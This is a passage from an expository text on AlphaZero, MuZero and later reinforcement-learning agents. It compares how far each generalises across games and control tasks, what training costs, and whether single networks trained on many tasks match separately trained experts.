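These sizes are fixed when training begins. A filter in the first layer covers a 3 × 3 patch of the board on every plane, so it has 9 × 119 = 1,071 weights in chess and 9 × 362 = 3,258 in shogi. The chess network has no weights for the other 243 shogi planes and no output for dropping a captured piece back on the board, which is a basic move in shogi.

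An engineer could make the array sizes match by padding the smaller arrays with zeros. The chess network would then accept a shogi position, but its moves would make no sense, because its parameters depend on what each plane and output represented in chess. A plane that marked bishops during training might now mark lances, and an output that represented a knight move might now represent something else.

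The middle of the network, or body, is the same size in every game. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaZero's body as 20 blocks with 256 planes in each layer. Each block has two layers, and each layer has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights, so the body has about 23.6 million weights. An engineer could copy all of these from a trained chess network into a new shogi network and attach new layers at both ends. DeepMind instead started the shogi network from random weights, and later researchers had to test whether sharing a network between games helps.

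The exact encoding of moves seems to matter little. When Silver and colleagues replaced the planes of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, as in Go, training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost the same.

### The price of a fourth expert

The three experts took 44 + 24 + 21 = 89 million games of self-play. A fourth expert, for a game about as hard to learn as shogi, would have needed another 24 million, for a total of 113 million. With a transfer ratio of 0.5 instead of AlphaZero's 1, it would have needed 12 million.

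The 89 million games DeepMind used were more than the programs needed to beat strong opponents. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, the shogi program Elmo after 110,000, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 165,000. If self-play ran at a steady pace, those points came after about 19 million games of chess, 4 million of shogi and 5 million of Go. Overtaking all three opponents would then have taken about 28 million games, less than a third of the full amount, but a program for a fourth game would still have had to start training from scratch.

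### MuZero's sixty training runs

MuZero needed 60 training runs, one for each of 57 Atari games and three board games. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 16 of Google's AI processors to train the network and 1,000 to play the games it learned from. For each Atari game, they used 8 for training and 32 for play. Running all 60 at once would have occupied 5,328 processors (3 × 1,016 + 57 × 40).

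Each Atari run lasted 12 hours and used 20 billion frames of play. At the console's 60 frames a second, this is more than ten years of play for one game, and about 600 years for all 57. A 58th game would have required another ten years of play, even if it closely resembled one of the others.

DeepMind chose to train a separate MuZero network for each of the 57 Atari games, and differences in array size can't explain why. MuZero received every game in the same form, as the last 32 screens at a resolution of 96 × 96 and the last 32 actions, and all the games used the same 18 joystick actions. One network would therefore have fitted all 57 games without padding.

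A variant called MuZero Reanalyze learned each game from scratch with much less play. It searched positions from old games again with the latest parameters, which gave better targets without any new play. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of the usual amount, it reached a median human-normalised score of 731%, compared with 2,041% for the full version. Its transfer ratio was still 1, meaning that learning one game did not reduce the amount of play needed to learn the next.

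### Two sets of settings

AlphaZero had nearly one configuration for everything. MuZero had two, one for board games and one for Atari.

| | Chess, shogi and Go | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| History in the input | 8 positions (100 in chess) | 32 screens and 32 actions |
| Discount per step | none | 0.997 |
| Stored experience | latest 1 million games | latest 125,000 sequences of 200 moves |
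| Choice of training examples | uniformly at random | more often where the value estimate was far off |
| Examples per batch | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Error in the value | squared difference | cross-entropy over 601 levels |

Some of the differences are for convenience. MuZero uses 50 simulations in Atari, which saves time and is enough because there are few actions to compare. It also stores less experience for Atari, because screens take up more memory than board positions.

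The discount changes the agent's objective. It multiplies a reward *n* steps away by 0.997ⁿ, so a reward 231 steps ahead counts for half and one 1,000 steps ahead for about 5%. Board games have no discount, so a win on move 200 is worth as much as a win on move 20.

MuZero uses a different error measure for Atari because Atari rewards vary so much in size that squared error made training less stable. There, the network assigns probabilities to 601 possible levels of value instead of predicting a single number.

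The long position history that MuZero receives in chess is a small exception to the idea that it learned without the rules. A chess game can end in a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and eight positions are too few to show when this is near. Schrittwieser and colleagues extended the history to 100 positions so that MuZero could predict draws correctly. MuZero still had to learn the rule from its games, but its designers used their knowledge of the rule to choose its input.

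MuZero used the same settings for all 57 Atari games. This matters when comparing scores because researchers can raise a program's score by tuning its settings separately for each game, as they did for UNREAL, an earlier program in the same comparison.

### Where the algorithm failed

MuZero scored below the human tester in six of the 57 games:

| | Random play | Human tester | MuZero | Human-normalised score |
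|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0% |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 3% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 | 22% |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 | −11% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −101% |

If passing a game means matching the human tester, MuZero's training algorithm is general over 51 of the 57 games but not over all of them. A high median score doesn't change this, because a score of zero in any game still counts as a failure.

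MuZero's score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge is easy to understand because a player must wait a long time for the first points. If no practice game earns a point, every reward and value in the training data is zero, and more training of the same kind only adds more zeros. The search then has no basis for preferring one action to another.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the agents from positions that human experts had reached, which can be closer to a reward. From these positions, MuZero averaged 57 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,182 for the human tester. Two earlier programs, R2D2 and Ape-X, had scored over 2,000 from the usual start, so learning methods of the time could make some progress in the game.

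A person who had played Pitfall would start Montezuma's Revenge already knowing to jump over pits and climb ladders. MuZero had to learn such things again in each game, and could do so only where rewards for them came soon enough.

### What had to change for new kinds of task

In all of MuZero's games, including the ones it failed at, the program can list the possible actions, and a model that predicts a single outcome for each action works well enough. In the board games, both players also see the whole position. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random outcomes for future work and noted that their method didn't directly address games like poker. More training would not have removed these limits, so researchers had to change the algorithm.

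Whenever MuZero's search adds a position to its tree, it lists every action available there. Some tasks have too many actions to list. A simulated human body with 56 controls would have 3⁵⁶ combinations, about 5 × 10²⁶, even if each control had only three settings, and real joints move continuously.

Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions from the network's policy and searches only those. The sampling needs a correction. A likely action turns up often in the sample, and if the search also favoured it for being likely, it would count the same preference twice. The search therefore uses a prior proportional to

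(share of the sample / probability of being drawn) × policy probability

Suppose the policy gives action A a probability of 40% and action B 2%, and a sample of 20 contains A eight times and B once. A's prior is proportional to (0.40 / 0.40) × 0.40 = 0.40 and B's to (0.05 / 0.02) × 0.02 = 0.05, so A's prior is 8 times B's. Without dividing by the policy's probabilities, it would be 160 times B's, and the search would hardly ever explore B.

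A small sample of the possible actions was enough. In Go, a version that considered 50 of the 362 moves played nearly as well as one that considered them all, although Hubert and colleagues ran each version only once. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, considering three of the 18 actions worked nearly as well as considering all of them, but two were too few. The method also worked on the body with 56 controls, where it beat earlier results with less than a tenth of the practice.

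Hubert and colleagues changed the network as well as the search. For inputs that were lists of joint angles rather than images, they replaced the sliding filters with layers that connect every input to every output. They added a memory for tests with delays and missing information. Sampled MuZero beat its rivals on most of these tests, but on the hardest version of the humanoid task it scored 1.19, slightly below its three rivals, which scored between 1.26 and 1.40. It scored 289 on the easiest version.

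MuZero's model predicts one next state for each action. In backgammon, the right reply depends on the dice, so MuZero can't use a single predicted future to plan a different reply to each roll. Chance causes the same problem outside games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of wireless networks, whose users move unpredictably.

*Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) offered one solution, which combines a model that learns a set of possible responses from the environment with a search that branches over them. This method outperformed a version of MuZero at a form of chess where the opponent is part of an unpredictable environment.

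Stochastic MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2022 in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, models each step in two parts. The model first predicts the "afterstate", the situation after the player's action but before any chance event. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved and before the next roll. The model then predicts the possible chance outcomes and their probabilities. The search chooses actions as usual but samples chance outcomes according to these probabilities.

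The model learns the possible chance outcomes in each game from experience. Julian Schrittwieser reported in a 2022 blog post that it settled on 21 outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and one in Go. It outperformed the strongest setting of GNU Backgammon, a leading program, with a much smaller search. At 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random, it surpassed programs that planned with the exact rules. It also played Go as well as the original MuZero, so in this case handling a wider range of games did not reduce its playing strength.

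But *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) has a separate configuration for each of three games. The program for 2048 runs 100 simulations per move and trains for 20 million steps, while the one for backgammon runs 1,600 and trains for 8 million. The configuration for Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, has a much smaller network and adds a second one that tracks the program's average behaviour. The backgammon configuration also includes the largest possible score, a kind of prior knowledge that MuZero did not use in Atari, although according to a comment in the code this isn't strictly necessary.

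Games with hidden information, such as poker, need a different kind of search. A chess position has the same value however the players reached it, but the value of a large poker bet with a weak hand depends on how often the player makes such bets with strong hands, because the opponent will draw conclusions from the bet. The best strategy may also be random, as in rock, paper, scissors, where someone who always plays rock loses to anyone who notices. AlphaZero's search, however, is designed to settle on one best move.

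In *Student of Games*, Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) replaced this search with one based on regret. For each option, the program adds up how much better it would have done by choosing that option than by following its current strategy. It then plays the options in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals are 2 for rock, 6 for paper and −1 for scissors, it plays rock 25% of the time, paper 75% and scissors never. When two copies of the program keep doing this against each other, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy.

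The network also changed. It takes the public information and a probability for each hand that each player might hold, and it returns a value for every such hand. The search alternates between updating regrets and adding new positions to its tree. Schmid and colleagues proved that, apart from network errors, the amount an opponent could exploit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of search rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound.

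Student of Games learned chess, Go, two-player Texas hold'em, and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive whose position is usually hidden. It beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available poker program, by a small but clear margin. It also won 55% of its Scotland Yard games against the best existing program, which searched far more positions.

It was weaker in games with no hidden information. In one Go match, it won 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search is more efficient when both players see everything, and describe the gap as a trade-off for the program's generality.

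Like AlphaZero, Student of Games produced a separate expert for each game, and its search and training also differed somewhat between games. Its search adds one move at a time in chess and Go but all the moves at once in games with hidden information. In poker it chooses among four or five actions instead of about 20,000. Training ran for 3 million steps in chess, 1 million in Go and up to 17 million in Scotland Yard.

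The three extensions make algorithmic generality look more like something researchers widened by hand than something AlphaZero already had. Each removed an assumption that the original games had allowed. The gains did not automatically combine. Student of Games can handle hidden cards, but it has to list every hand a player might hold, which takes too much computation in some games. It also lacks the sampling that Sampled MuZero uses for long lists of actions.

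### One recipe for 150 tasks

Two papers published in *Nature* in 2025 presented methods meant to reduce the human work needed for each new kind of task. The first introduced DreamerV3. Its original preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), applied DreamerV3 to more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, robot control and Minecraft, using the same settings for all of them.

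Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment. MuZero uses its model to search before each move, while DreamerV3 trains on short futures simulated by its model and then acts without looking ahead. DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct its observations, which MuZero doesn't.

The hard part of using one configuration is that numbers come in very different sizes. A reward of 1 may be a triumph in one task and trivial in another. DreamerV3 therefore compresses large numbers with the function

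symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into about 0.7, 1,000 into 6.9 and 1,000,000 into 13.8. It leaves small numbers almost unchanged and treats negative numbers in the same way. The program also measures the spread of the total rewards it has been getting and scales them down when the spread is large. It doesn't scale up small ones, because doing so would magnify noise in tasks where it has barely scored yet. Such devices adjust automatically what an engineer would otherwise adjust by hand.

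With them, DreamerV3 outperformed methods that experts had tuned for particular domains. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a planned series of lessons. Collecting them takes a long chain of steps, such as gathering wood and making an iron pickaxe. MuZero's failure at Montezuma's Revenge therefore doesn't show that every agent starting from random parameters will fail when rewards are rare. A better algorithm can sometimes make up for the lack of knowledge from other tasks.

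DreamerV3 still trains a separate agent for each task, so the agent that finds diamonds in Minecraft can't play Pong. Hafner and colleagues reduced the human effort of adapting the algorithm to a new domain, which the transfer ratio doesn't measure. An engineer who would have spent a month tuning a program for a new robot might now skip the tuning, but the robot still has to learn everything from its own practice.

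The second paper, Oh and colleagues' *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), describes a program that discovered a learning rule, which determines how an agent's parameters change in response to experience. People wrote AlphaZero's learning rule, in the form of the loss. The program discovered its rule from the experience of many agents in many environments, keeping changes that helped the agents learn.

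This is a form of meta-learning in which the computer discovers the rule, and it lets something learned in one game affect training in another. DreamerV3's settings also depend partly on earlier tasks, but there its designers did the learning, by trying alternatives and rejecting those that didn't work across domains.

A discovered learning rule can lower the transfer ratio even if every new agent starts from random parameters. Suppose that finding the rule takes 500 million games, and that each new expert then needs 10 million games of training instead of 20 million. The ratio is 0.5, and after 50 new experts the rule has saved as many games as it took to find. The experts share only the rule they learned with, so none of them can play another's game.

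## Training one planning agent on many games

DeepMind trained a separate MuZero agent for each of 60 games, but planning with a learned model doesn't require a new network for each task. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent, EZ-M, on 14 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, such as walking, clearing hurdles and sitting down. EZ-M belongs to the MuZero family and still searches a tree of simulated actions before it moves.

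Separate networks were therefore not strictly necessary. It is less clear whether a joint agent performs as well as separate ones, and whether learning one task reduces the training needed for the next. In the best comparisons so far, joint agents performed about as well as separate ones on 18 control tasks and on 26 Atari games, though in Atari both were far weaker than MuZero.

### Four obstacles to sharing a network

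AlphaZero's chess and shogi networks take arrays of different sizes. Robots pose the same problem, because one may have more joints than another. The usual remedy is to put all tasks into a common format. Liu and colleagues pad short lists of measurements with zeros up to a fixed length. They also use one list of actions for all tasks and mask out those the current task doesn't allow.

Even with a common format, an agent can't tell which task to do if two tasks look alike. A robot arm in front of a desk might have to open a drawer or press a button, and the view is the same in both cases. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) therefore add a written instruction, such as "Push the soccer ball to the goal location." Numbering the tasks would also distinguish them, but the agent wouldn't know what a new number meant, whereas a sentence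 can describe a new task in familiar words.

The second obstacle is that rewards differ in size. Training reduces the total error over all tasks, so tasks with large rewards can dominate the total. If values are around 1,000 in one game and around 1 in another, and the network is off by 10% in both, the squared errors are 10,000 and 0.01. Training then mostly reduces the error in the first game. Predicting probabilities over fixed levels of value, as MuZero does in Atari, helps because the error no longer grows with the size of the reward. Hansen and colleagues also put values on a logarithmic scale.

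A task can also dominate training if it supplies most of the stored experience. In EZ-M, Liu and colleagues store each task's experience separately and control how much they draw from each store. Removing this feature hurt performance more than removing any other they tested.

The third obstacle is interference, which arises when two tasks require conflicting changes to the same parameters. If a network has two parameters, for example, training might need to change them by +4 and +1 to improve at game A, but by −1 and +1 to improve at game B. Joint training adds these changes, giving +3 and +2. We can estimate the effect on each game by multiplying each combined change by the change that game needed and adding the products. The result for A is 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14, an improvement. The result for B is 3 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = −1, so the network gets slightly worse at B.

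One remedy is to weight each game's changes before adding them together, with the weights chosen to reduce the conflict. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight Atari games. The weighting made each training step about 40% slower and helped in only some of the games.

They had more success with a mixture of experts, a network divided into sub-networks, with a router that selects which ones to use. In their agent, ScaleZero, each of these layers has eight specialist sub-networks and one that every input uses. The router picks one specialist for each input. Two games that use different specialists can't disturb each other's parameters there. Pu and colleagues estimate the expected conflict between two games as roughly

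G · U / (a · b)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of specialists that the two games use, *U* is the number they have in common, and *G* is the largest conflict possible on one specialist. If each game uses two specialists and they have one in common, both games select it a quarter of the time (1/2 × 1/2), so the estimate is G/4. With no overlap, it is close to zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Mixture-of-World Models*, also divide up the part of the network that compresses images, because a single shared model predicts very different tasks poorly.

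The last obstacle is that a network can lose plasticity, its ability to keep learning. Pu and colleagues studied this problem by training an earlier agent, from *UniZero* (2024), on the same eight Atari games. UniZero learned Pong and kept its skill, but its scores in Seaquest and Chopper Command rose at first and then collapsed. As they fell, more of the network's neurons became dormant, with outputs close to zero. A dormant neuron barely affects the network's output, so training barely adjusts it and it tends to stay dormant. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to gradients from the easy games overwhelming those from the harder ones.

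Fixing the overall size of the hidden state prevented the collapse but limited how well the agent played in the end. The mixture of experts kept the neurons active and gave the largest and most consistent gains of all the changes tested.

A variant of ScaleZero stops training on a task once the agent reaches a target score. At intervals, the training program freezes the existing parameters and adds a small set of new ones for the remaining tasks. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices, which have far fewer weights than a full matrix. For example, a 768 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 768 matrix have 98,304 weights in total, compared with 589,824 in a 768 × 768 matrix. On 18 control tasks, the variant matched separately trained agents with 71.5% of the practice that ordinary ScaleZero needed. Pu and colleagues have not yet tried it on Atari.

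### Early work on moving between games

Some earlier researchers dealt with the mismatch between games without training one agent on all of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Goldwaser and Thielscher, 2020) adapts AlphaZero to any perfect-information game whose rules are written in the Game Description Language, a logical notation. In general game playing competitions, a program first sees a game's rules just before play and has about ten minutes to prepare.

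Their program converts the rules into a network of simple logical statements, such as whether a piece stands on a certain square. It feeds the current values of all 1,000 to 5,000 statements into a neural network, whose layers it sizes automatically. Each layer is half the size of the one before until only 50 neurons remain, and the network then branches into a policy and a value for each player. Nobody has to design input planes for a new board, and a game can have three players, simultaneous moves or a shared goal.

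Goldwaser and Thielscher compared their program with UCT, a tree search that judges positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. Their program won 49 or 50 of 50 games of Breakthrough, a two-player board game, after only 400 games of self-play, which took just over ten hours on an ordinary computer. It also did better than UCT in a three-player version of Pac-Man. It never beat UCT at Babel, in which three players build a tower together.

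The program still trains a new network for every game, so its transfer ratio is 1, like AlphaZero's. Goldwaser and Thielscher automated work that DeepMind's engineers had done by hand, which made the algorithm more general but not the agents it trains.

*Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) describes experiments that reused trained parameters across games. Networks like AlphaZero's often have layers with separate weights for every point on the board, which tie them to one board size. These experiments used fully convolutional networks, whose sliding filters can cover a board of any size. The games came from Ludii, a large library that describes all its games in one system, so parts of one game's input can correspond to parts of another's. The researchers tested the networks on a new game before and after further training.

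*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) reports tests of an agent based on MuZero in two settings. Procgen is a set of games with automatically generated levels, so researchers can measure generalisation within a game by testing the agent on levels it has never seen. Meta-World has 50 tasks for the same robot arm, which lets researchers test whether practice at some tasks helps with others.

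### Many tasks for one body

Liu and colleagues had good reason to expect joint training to work for a robot. Walking and running have different goals, but the same push from the same leg has the same physical effect in both. A model that predicts the effects of actions can therefore learn from all the tasks at once, even when the best action differs from task to task.

They turn this into a calculation. Let d_dyn be the experience needed to learn the physics and d_rew the experience needed to learn the rewards of one task. For K tasks, agents that share nothing need

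K · (d_dyn + d_rew)

while an agent that learns the physics once needs only

d_dyn + K · d_rew

If the physics takes 900,000 steps to learn and each set of rewards takes 100,000, nine separate agents need 9 million steps in total and one joint agent needs 1.8 million. Each task after the first would have a transfer ratio of 0.1.

This calculation is optimistic because it leaves out the experience needed to learn how to act in each task and assumes that the tasks exercise the same physics. A robot that has only walked has had little chance to learn what happens when its legs press against its body in a chair. EZ-M did poorly at the harder of two sitting tasks, scoring 305 against 806 for BRC, a joint agent that doesn't plan. Liu and colleagues suspect that contact between parts of the body is hard to predict.

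They tested EZ-M on two sets of tasks from the HumanoidBench benchmark, nine without hand control and 14 with it. The benchmark sets a success score for each task. EZ-M reached that score in five of the nine tasks and five of the 14, so by this standard it has single-agent generality over only part of each set.

EZ-M still outscored agents trained separately with TD-MPC2, another planning program, in 13 of the 14 tasks with hands. In running, it scored 818, compared with 33 for the separate agent. Without hands, the scores were much closer, and the separate agents did better in five of the nine tasks. But EZ-M and TD-MPC2 are different algorithms, so these results don't isolate the effect of joint training.

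In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained EZ-M on one, four or nine tasks at a time and compared its average score on the same eight tasks. The average rose with the number of tasks, although they report using the same total number of steps each time. They also measured how similar the directions were in which different tasks changed the parameters. The directions were more similar for walking and running than for walking and crawling, as one would expect if the agent was sharing what walking and running have in common.

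Joint training also took little compute in this case. EZ-M has 16 million parameters, and its run on nine tasks took about ten hours on two graphics processors, while BRC has a billion parameters and took more than 40 hours on one. However, all of EZ-M's tasks use the same robot, and Liu and colleagues expect joint training to help less when bodies or physics differ.

### Two hundred control tasks

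*TD-MPC2* (2023) tested the program of that name on 104 control tasks with varied bodies and goals. TD-MPC2 plans by trying out short sequences of actions in its learned model, rather than by growing a search tree. It refines the promising sequences and carries out the first action of the resulting sequence. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a single TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters could solve 80 tasks. That model learned offline, using only a fixed collection of recorded experience.

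Hansen and colleagues extended the method to Newt, an agent that does practise. Newt trains on 200 tasks in ten groups, including robot arms, walking robots and 27 Atari tasks. It outperformed the other joint agents they tested and could adapt to new tasks with a little more training.

But learning 200 tasks from scratch would have required a great deal of trial and error, so Hansen and colleagues first trained a separate expert TD-MPC2 agent for each task, then used these agents to give Newt between 10 and 40 demonstrations per task. Newt therefore shows that one network can hold many skills, but not that joint training works without first training a separate agent for each task.

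It isn't clear that planning contributes much either. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Newt with MR.Q, an agent that also learns to predict the results of its actions but uses the predictions only to improve its network's internal description of the situation, not to look ahead. On the 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster than Newt, and both finished at about the same level. MR.Q also needed less computing time because it didn't plan. This fits MuZero's results in Atari, where search added little to what the network had already learned.

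Obando-Ceron and colleagues then gave both agents 28 unfamiliar tasks. Before any practice, MR.Q's average normalised score was 0.13 and Newt's was 0.09, so neither agent could do the new tasks well without further training. After 200,000 more training steps, MR.Q scored 0.62 and Newt scored 0.55. These later scores alone aren't enough to calculate a transfer ratio.

### From eight Atari games to 26

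The comparison is more direct on Atari, where researchers have trained the same kind of agent both on several games together and on each game separately. UniZero keeps MuZero's tree search but builds its learned model from a transformer, the type of network used in language models, so it can draw on a longer history. The jointly trained version uses one format for all games, as MuZero did. The games share the transformer and the image-processing layers, but each has its own output layers.

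| | One joint agent: mean | Separate agents: mean | One joint agent: median | Separate agents: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniZero, 8 Atari games | 46% | 32% | 41% | 17% |
| UniZero, 26 Atari games | 31% | 38% | 16% | 21% |
| ScaleZero, 26 Atari games | 39% | 38% | 16% | 21% |
| ScaleZero, 18 control tasks | 770 points | 787 points | 887 points | 875 points |

The Atari figures are human-normalised scores. The separate agents in every row are UniZero agents.

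The agent trained jointly on eight games did better than the separate agents in six of them. In Alien, it scored 1,003, compared with 580 for the separate agent. *UniZero* suggests that the Alien score benefited from the game's resemblance to Ms. Pacman, since both take place in mazes. The joint agent also had a larger network, and making that network larger improved its scores, so size could explain part of the advantage. MuZero did much worse when trained jointly on these games, with a mean of 22%.

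Joint training lost its advantage with 26 games. *UniZero* reported comparable mean scores for joint and separate training, but in a later comparison by Pu and colleagues, the joint agent was clearly behind. Their own ScaleZero, which uses a mixture of experts, matched the separate agents' mean but not their median. A few high scores can raise a mean, so ScaleZero still did a little worse than a separate agent on a typical game.

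ScaleZero also came close to separate agents outside Atari. On the 18 control tasks, its mean score was 2% lower and its median slightly higher. It matched the separate agents in three of the four text adventures and scored 280 against their 295 in the fourth. However, Pu and colleagues trained one ScaleZero agent on the 26 Atari games, another on the control tasks and a third on the text adventures. They leave joint training across all 48 tasks to future work.

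The separate agents have a mean score of 38%, so the word "expert" hardly fits them. Agents in these experiments train for at most 400,000 steps per game, or 1.6 million frames. MuZero used at least 12,500 times as many frames and scored far higher. Two agents that are still learning the basics may score alike even if one would later fall behind. ScaleZero's results therefore don't show that a joint agent could match MuZero's fully trained separate agents.

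Joint training was also expensive. Pu and colleagues give the training times, from which one can work out the total use of their graphics processors:

| | One ScaleZero agent | Separate UniZero agents |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games: parameters | 366 million | 26 × 44 million = 1.14 billion |
| 26 Atari games: processor time | 8 processors × 6 days = 48 days | 26 × 7 hours = 7.6 days |
| 18 control tasks: parameters | 340 million | 18 × 26 million = 470 million |
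| 18 control tasks: processor time | 8 processors × 2 days = 16 days | 18 × 3 hours = 2.3 days |

In Atari, the joint agent has about a third as many parameters as the 26 separate agents combined, but it took more than six times as much processor time to train, because joint training runs every game through one large network while each separate agent uses a small one. Training separate agents would have been the better choice for someone who only wanted good scores in these games.

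### Four board games in one language model

The work closest to AlphaZero's own games is DeepMind's *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024). It describes a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters trained to play chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex.

They avoid the mismatch between boards by writing everything as text, so a larger board only makes the text longer. Each example starts with the name of the game, followed by the position square by square. The model then lists legal moves with a value for each.

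Like MuZero's model, this one also replaces the game's rules during search. Given a position and a move, it can write out the next position, and it detects when a game has ended. The search therefore doesn't need a chess program to determine which moves are legal. It needs a policy, which the model doesn't output directly, so Schultz and colleagues calculate one from the values. The best few moves receive most of the probability, and every legal move receives a small share so that the search can still explore it. If the model's output breaks the required format, the search assigns the position a value of minus infinity and avoids it.

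With this search, the agent reached grandmaster level in chess while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to search without a separate program, by working through possible moves and replies in a long text.

Unlike AlphaZero, the agent did not learn from self-play. Its training values came from strong existing programs, including Stockfish for chess and other specialised engines for Connect Four and Hex. Stockfish measures an advantage *c* in hundredths of a pawn, and Schultz and colleagues convert this into a chance of winning:

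win % = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·c)) − 1)

A lead of one pawn (c = 100) becomes about 59%. The model learns to predict which of 64 ranges this percentage falls into. All four games use the same 0 to 100% scale, so differences in reward size are not a problem.

This is good evidence that one network can play several board games well, but it learned from a separate expert for each game, as Newt did. Schultz and colleagues measured its strength against engines built for particular games. Testing whether Hex and Connect Four improved or weakened its chess would require training the same model on chess alone.

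### When tasks help one another

The clearest gains come from tasks that have something specific in common. EZ-M's tasks share a body and its physics, and adding tasks improved its average score. Alien and Ms. Pacman both have mazes, although the larger network makes it harder to attribute their gains to that similarity. The full set of 26 Atari games has much less in common, and training on them together seems to give little overall benefit. ScaleZero's mean score is almost the same as that of the separate agents, so losses in some games roughly cancel any gains in others.

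ScaleZero's design suggests the same conclusion. Its largest improvement came from routing games through different parts of the network, which Goldfeder and colleagues allowed as an exception in their case for specialisation. Routing reduces interference between games, but it also limits how much training on one game can improve play in another. An agent with perfect routing and no shared parts would amount to a set of separate networks in one program, with a transfer ratio of 1.

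If the goal is the highest score in each game, separate networks still look like the better choice. In Atari they take less processor time and have reached far higher scores, and they avoid interference between games. A joint agent makes more sense when tasks are closely related, experience is hard to collect, or new tasks keep arriving. DeepMind's board games fit these conditions poorly, since there were only three and self-play could supply millions of games of each. None of these experiments trained one network on chess, shogi and Go together through self-play, so they don't show how much strength AlphaZero would have lost by sharing one.

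## How agents competent at many tasks were built

Pu and colleagues trained one ScaleZero agent for Atari games and another for robot control. DeepMind had already trained a single network, Gato, for both in 2022, though Gato copied recorded play and did no planning. It could also caption images, hold simple conversations and stack blocks with a real robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) contrasts Gato with MuZero, which has different weights for each game.

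### One format for 604 tasks

Gato is a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters. It works with tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a small piece of data. A fragment of a word becomes a number below 32,000, and a button press becomes a number below 1,024. For continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, Gato compresses the value to between −1 and 1, sorts it into one of 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the bin number. A force that comes out as 0.5 falls into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. Gato splits images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and joins all the data into one sequence.

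Gato learned by predicting the next token in recorded play. The recordings of simulated tasks came from strong agents, each trained on a particular environment. Reed and colleagues got good results by keeping only episodes that scored at least 80% as high as the expert. Text and captioned images made up about 15% of the training data.

In the control tests, Gato received the start of a successful demonstration to show it which task to do, whereas Newt receives a written instruction.

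Gato scored more than halfway from random play to the expert's level on over 450 of its 604 tasks. By that standard, it had single-agent generality over about three-quarters of the list. It did less well by a stricter standard, matching the average human in 23 of 51 Atari games, and the specialists that supplied its Atari data played better than it did. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, which matched humans in 44 games. In the other seven, the experts it copied were also below human level. Training on the other domains therefore seems to have made Gato considerably worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network might recover the lost skill, but they had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

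The common format let one network train on all this data, but most of the skill came from the specialists. For most of the control tasks, someone had to train a specialist before Gato could learn the task.

### Learning from good and bad play

In the same month, *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) described a network with 200 million parameters that plays 41 Atari games. Its training data came from DQN, an early program that learned Atari games one at a time. The data covered each DQN agent's progress from beginner to expert, with 100 million steps per game and 4.1 billion in total.

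A network that simply imitates such recordings will often play like a beginner. Lee and colleagues therefore trained theirs to predict the return, meaning the points still to come, before predicting an action. During play, the program favours high returns by choosing among them according to

log P(R) + κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

where P(R) is the network's probability for return R, and κ is 10. Returns run from −20 to 100. Suppose the network gives a return of 40 a probability of 0.3 and a return of 60 a probability of 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of the higher return by e^(10 × 20/120), or about 5.3, so 60 is now the likelier choice. The network then produces an action that fits this return. A return that almost never follows such a position stays unlikely, which keeps the program from aiming for impossible scores.

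Averaged over the middle half of the games, the network scored 126% on the human-normalised scale, compared with 101% for the recorded play. It beat plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games. A network that learned all the games together by trial and error had a median of only 68%, which suggests that much of the first network's performance came from learning from recorded play.

Agents trained on a single game still did best, and MuZero had scored far higher on a larger set of games. Lee and colleagues had also chosen only games in which DQN did much better than random play, leaving out those it could hardly learn.

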